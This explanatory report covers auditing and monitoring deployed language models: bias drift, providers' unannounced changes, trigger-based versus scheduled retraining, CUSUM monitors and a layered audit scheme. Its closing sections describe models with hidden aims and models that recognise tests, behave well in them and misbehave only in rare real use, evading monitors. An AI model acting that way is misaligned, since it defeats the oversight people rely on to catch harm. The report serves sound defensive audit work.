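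Five weeks after the second round, gpt-4.1's results were almost the same, which suggests that the change over the year was more than ordinary variation. But over the same five weeks, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1's preference for elite founders grew by about a quarter, measured in standard deviations. Facchini repeated the test on each model only once, so can't rule out noise. Still, five weeks is roughly the horizon that Zhang and Esposito estimated for evaluations of the job-interviewing agent.

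The advantage for founders from elite universities did persist, appearing in all 16 runs of the original pitch, whatever the model or date. An auditor could therefore make a lasting claim about the direction of the bias in this group of language models, but not about its size in a particular one.

Bias can also shrink on one measure while growing on another. Among founders who received money, DeepSeek's older model gave those from elite universities €30,435 more than the rest, and its successor gave them €9,403 more. But elite founders' advantage in funding rate grew from 7 percentage points to 33. An auditor who remeasured only the amounts would have reported an improvement.

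### Changes that nobody announces

Facchini concludes that a change to the model should trigger a new audit, whatever the date. Google, for example, released gemini-3.7-flash on 13 August 2026 and by 8 October was redirecting requests for it to gemini-3.8-flash. If the model had been audited on release day and then yearly, those requests would have gone to a model the audit didn't cover for about ten months before the next audit.

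The auditor has to learn of a change in time to act on it. Providers' stated notice periods for retiring a generally available model range from none to six months.

| Provider or host | Stated minimum notice | Notice given for a model in the study |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 6 months | 3 months |
| Mistral | 6 months | 3 months |
| Anthropic | 60 days | No retirement to compare |
| Together AI (hosting DeepSeek) | 2 to 3 weeks, or 3 days for a redirect | Only the removal date is known |
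| Google | None stated | 3.5 months |

In the two cases where Facchini could compare promised notice with actual notice, the provider gave half of what it had promised. OpenAI's policy allows shorter notice for safety or compliance reasons. Providers make these promises in documentation they can edit at any time, and none of the published contracts guarantees that a particular model will stay the same.

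Changes in how a provider runs an unchanged model are harder to use as triggers. OpenAI acknowledges that it changes its infrastructure settings a few times a year and that this can alter a model's output, but Facchini found no dates for these changes. Anthropic promises that a fixed version will stay the same, but the promise doesn't cover infrastructure, routing, default settings or safety filters, and a new filter can matter as much to a safety auditor as new weights.

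Sometimes the provider doesn't know about a change either. Three serving bugs at Anthropic in 2025 went undetected for weeks. A rule requiring an audit after every announced change would not have exposed them, because Anthropic had nothing to announce. The rule would also miss a change in who uses the model, for the same reason.

Facchini proposes that every response identify the model version that produced it. This would reveal replacements and redirects, but not necessarily a change in how a model is served, since Claude Fable 5.1's results shifted while its version label stayed the same. Customers can watch for such shifts with Chauvin and colleagues' hourly token-probability checks, but only on services that return the necessary data. Event-based audits therefore need a calendar limit, so that a missed event doesn't leave an old result in use indefinitely.

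### Whether a trigger beats a schedule

Two experiments have compared triggers with schedules, although both concern when to retrain a model, not when to audit it.

Rahman and Tabassum (2026), in *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift*, used records of 1.35 million loans. They trained a model to predict defaults using loans made before 2010, then followed it through nine years of new loans. Each retraining carried a penalty of 5 points, and each recalibration, which adjusts the predicted probabilities without changing how the model ranks borrowers, carried a penalty of 1. The triggered policy called for no action until the mix of borrowers had shifted past a threshold. The response then depended on the size of the shift and the model's performance.

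| Policy | Cost | Ranking accuracy (AUC) | Year-to-year instability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never update | 0 | 0.608 | 0.032 |
| Recalibrate every year | 9 | 0.608 | 0.042 |
| Retrain every year | 45 | 0.661 | 0.031 |
| Retrain or recalibrate when triggered | 12 | 0.641 | 0.029 |

AUC is the chance that the model rates a borrower who defaults as riskier than one who repays, so an AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. The trigger gave about 60% of the accuracy gain from yearly retraining at about a quarter of the cost.

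That comparison probably overstates the trigger's performance, because Rahman and Tabassum chose its thresholds using the same nine years on which they scored it. The differences in instability are also too small to rely on, since the uncertainty ranges overlap. One retraining and two recalibrations come to 7 cost points, not the reported 12. The other 5 may be for the initial training, which was not counted for the "never update" policy.

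The trigger reduced retraining but not inspections, because Rahman and Tabassum measured the model's accuracy every year under every policy. While the mix of borrowers stayed stable, the trigger would not have prompted retraining even if the model had become less accurate, for example because the same kinds of people began to default for new reasons.

*Confidence Is Not a Promise* (Brom, 2026) tested a trigger based on much less information. A small model called Laya sorted short messages into five intents. It decided alone when its confidence was high and passed the rest to a person. The target was for at least 95% of the decisions it made alone to be right. Reviewers checked a random 5% of those decisions, and retraining began once the checks made it 99% probable that accuracy had fallen below the target.

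Brom compared this trigger with eight alternatives. One retrained the model every 3,000 messages. Another never retrained it, but used the latest reviews to reset the confidence threshold for decisions without human review after every 500 messages. Each stream had 9,000 messages, and any change began somewhere between the 3,000th and the 5,000th. The change was new topics, swapped labels for some intents, or a switch from Portuguese to English, which was almost harmless. A wrong decision was assigned a cost of 10 and each human review a cost of 1. The table gives the average cost per message over 60 streams for each kind of change and 30 with no change.

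| Method | New topics | Swapped labels | New language | No change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrain when triggered | 0.764 | 0.825 | 0.402 | 0.433 |
| Retrain every 3,000 messages | 0.720 | 0.806 | 0.466 | 0.482 |
| Reset the confidence threshold every 500 | 0.668 | 0.773 | 0.413 | 0.442 |

When nothing harmful had happened, the trigger had the lowest average cost of all nine methods. It never retrained the model on an unchanged stream, while the schedule did so three times. But the trigger was slow to respond to harmful changes. Its first retraining came a median of 1,924 messages after the new topics appeared and 2,792 after the labels were swapped. Accuracy was below 95% in 86% of the 500-message blocks after the new topics appeared and in 93% of those after the label swap.

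The delay arose because reviewers checked only about 25 of the model's own decisions per block. The new topics lowered its accuracy by 6 percentage points, which adds an average of 1.5 errors to those 25 decisions. It takes several blocks to distinguish that increase from chance.

Scheduled retraining didn't do well either, with 83% and 62% of blocks below the target. Resetting the threshold did best, at 37% and 21%, because it sent far more messages to people. After the labels were swapped, resetting required 572 reviews per 1,000 messages, compared with 133 for the trigger. If each retraining also required 50 reviews, the schedule's advantage over the trigger in the two damaging cases was no longer detectable.

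Another trigger, a standard detector called DDM, retrained the model twice per stream on average when nothing had changed. The ADWIN detector never retrained the model in that case, but it also never reacted to the swapped labels.

### A running test that can be read every day

Checking a test every day makes a false alarm more likely over time. If a daily test has a 5% false-alarm rate and each day's result is independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in 30 days is 1 − 0.95^30, or 79%. A sequential test avoids this by limiting the chance of a false alarm over the whole run, however often someone checks it.

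Suppose a model normally gives a poor answer 1% of the time, and the provider wants to know if the rate reaches 2% (both assumed). Call these rates p₀ and p₁. The monitor starts with a score of 1 and updates it after each answer it checks:

- after a poor answer, multiply the score by p₁/p₀ = 2
- after a good answer, multiply it by (1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀) = 0.98/0.99

While the true rate is 1%, the average multiplier is 0.01 × 2 + 0.99 × (0.98/0.99) = 1, so the score behaves like a gambler's money in a fair game. By Ville's inequality, a gambler who starts with £1 and can't go into debt has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching £100. A provider that raises the alarm when the score reaches 100 therefore has at most a 1% chance of ever raising a false alarm, even if it checks the score after every answer.

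The score usually sinks towards zero during a long healthy period, which delays detection of a later fault. After 10,000 answers at the normal rate, it would typically be below one in a trillion. If a fault then doubled the rate, the score would need about 8,000 more answers just to climb back to 1. The usual remedy, which the statistician E. S. Page published in 1954, is to reset the score to 1 whenever it falls below 1. This version is called a cumulative sum test, or CUSUM.

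With the reset, a false alarm will come eventually, but the provider can choose how rarely. If the alarm goes off at a score of A, false alarms are on average at least A checked answers apart. The number of answers needed to detect a real rise to p₁ is about

ln(A) / [p₁ ln(p₁/p₀) + (1 − p₁) ln((1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀))]

| Average gap between false alarms, at least | Answers to detect a rise from 1% to 2% | Answers to detect a rise from 1% to 5% |
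|---|---|---|
| 10,000 answers | 2,350 | 220 |
| 100,000 answers | 2,940 | 280 |
| 1,000,000 answers | 3,530 | 330 |

The last column assumes a monitor set up with p₁ = 5%. Making false alarms ten times rarer adds only about 590 answers to the delay for the smaller rise. Checking more answers per day helps more, since it proportionally shortens the delay in days.

These guarantees depend on the normal rate being correct. In this example, the score tends to rise once the grading model flags more than 1.44% of answers as poor. If the grading model becomes stricter and flags 1.5%, it will set off the alarm even though the monitored model hasn't changed. The test is also of little use for very rare failures. Detecting a rise from one in a million to two in a million, with the alarm set at 100,000, would take about 30 million checked answers.

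### A combined scheme for a model updated daily

Suppose a provider updates a chatbot daily and serves a million requests a day, of which 1% normally get a poor answer. The provider could combine a quick test, a running monitor and a deep audit. The settings below are assumed, except those calculated from earlier examples.

Before each release, the provider runs 1,000 prompts and holds the new version if 21 or more answers are poor. A sound version gives 10 poor answers on average, so the provider would hold one needlessly about once every two years. The test would almost always stop an update that made poor answers five times as common, but would catch a doubling only 44% of the time. The provider should use new prompts each day and compare the scores with those of the last version that passed a deep audit.

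After release, a CUSUM monitor grades 1,000 real answers a day and raises an alarm when its score reaches 100,000. False alarms would come at least 100 days apart on average. The monitor would detect a doubling in the rate of poor answers in about three days, by which time users would have received about 30,000 extra poor answers. A second monitor, set to detect a fivefold rise, would take about seven hours. Grading ten times as many answers a day would make both monitors ten times as fast.

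**Auditors examine one version in depth every 32 days.** This is the cheapest interval in the earlier example. A monitor alarm, a serious incident, a new training method or a new tool for the model would bring the next audit forward. An outside auditor could also vary the dates so that the provider can't prepare. If the audit takes five days, the provider will have released five more versions before it gets the report. The provider therefore has to keep the audited copy and check whether later versions share any fault the auditors find.

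| Failure | Quick test | Running monitor | Deep audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| An update makes poor answers five times as common | Almost always, before release | Within hours | Rarely needed |
| An update doubles poor answers | 44% of the time | In about 3 days | Rarely needed |
| A supplier's unannounced serving change doubles poor answers | Perhaps, at the next release | In about 3 days | Rarely needed |
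| A small group of new users gets bad advice | No | Only if the group is large enough to affect the average | If auditors test similar requests |
| The model has a hidden aim that rarely shows | No | No | Sometimes |
| The grading model misses the same errors as the chatbot | No | No | If people or a different model do the grading |
| A new version does irreversible harm within an hour | Only if the prompts cover it | Too late | Too late |

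A hidden aim may last a long time if deep audits find it only sometimes. The AuditBench agent succeeded 35.5% of the time with ordinary chat. If a deep audit found a hidden aim at that rate, the aim would last 74 days on average, even assuming each audit were an independent attempt.

All three layers would miss some failures. If a model recognises tests, behaves well in them and misbehaves only in rare real conversations, it will pass the quick test and the behavioural part of the audit, and the monitor will probably never sample its bad answers. Grading every answer would help only if the grader could recognise the harm.

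When harm would be fast and irreversible, the provider has to act before anyone uses the model in a way that could cause it. One option is to delay use. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2" that the company would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research, which is work on making AI more capable. He called this an experiment. Fourteen days allows time for a five-day audit and nine days of repairs or further tests. The benefit depends on what the testers do in that time, since waiting alone doesn't reveal faults.

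Holding every version for 14 days would always leave the daily chatbot's users with a two-week-old model and delay repairs by two weeks. The provider could instead let each daily version answer ordinary questions once it passed the quick test, but reserve irreversible work, such as deleting customer records, for versions that had passed a deep audit. With an audit every 32 days that takes five days, the version doing that work would be up to 37 days old. If it needed an urgent repair, the provider would have to audit the repaired version before using it or stop the work until the next audit.
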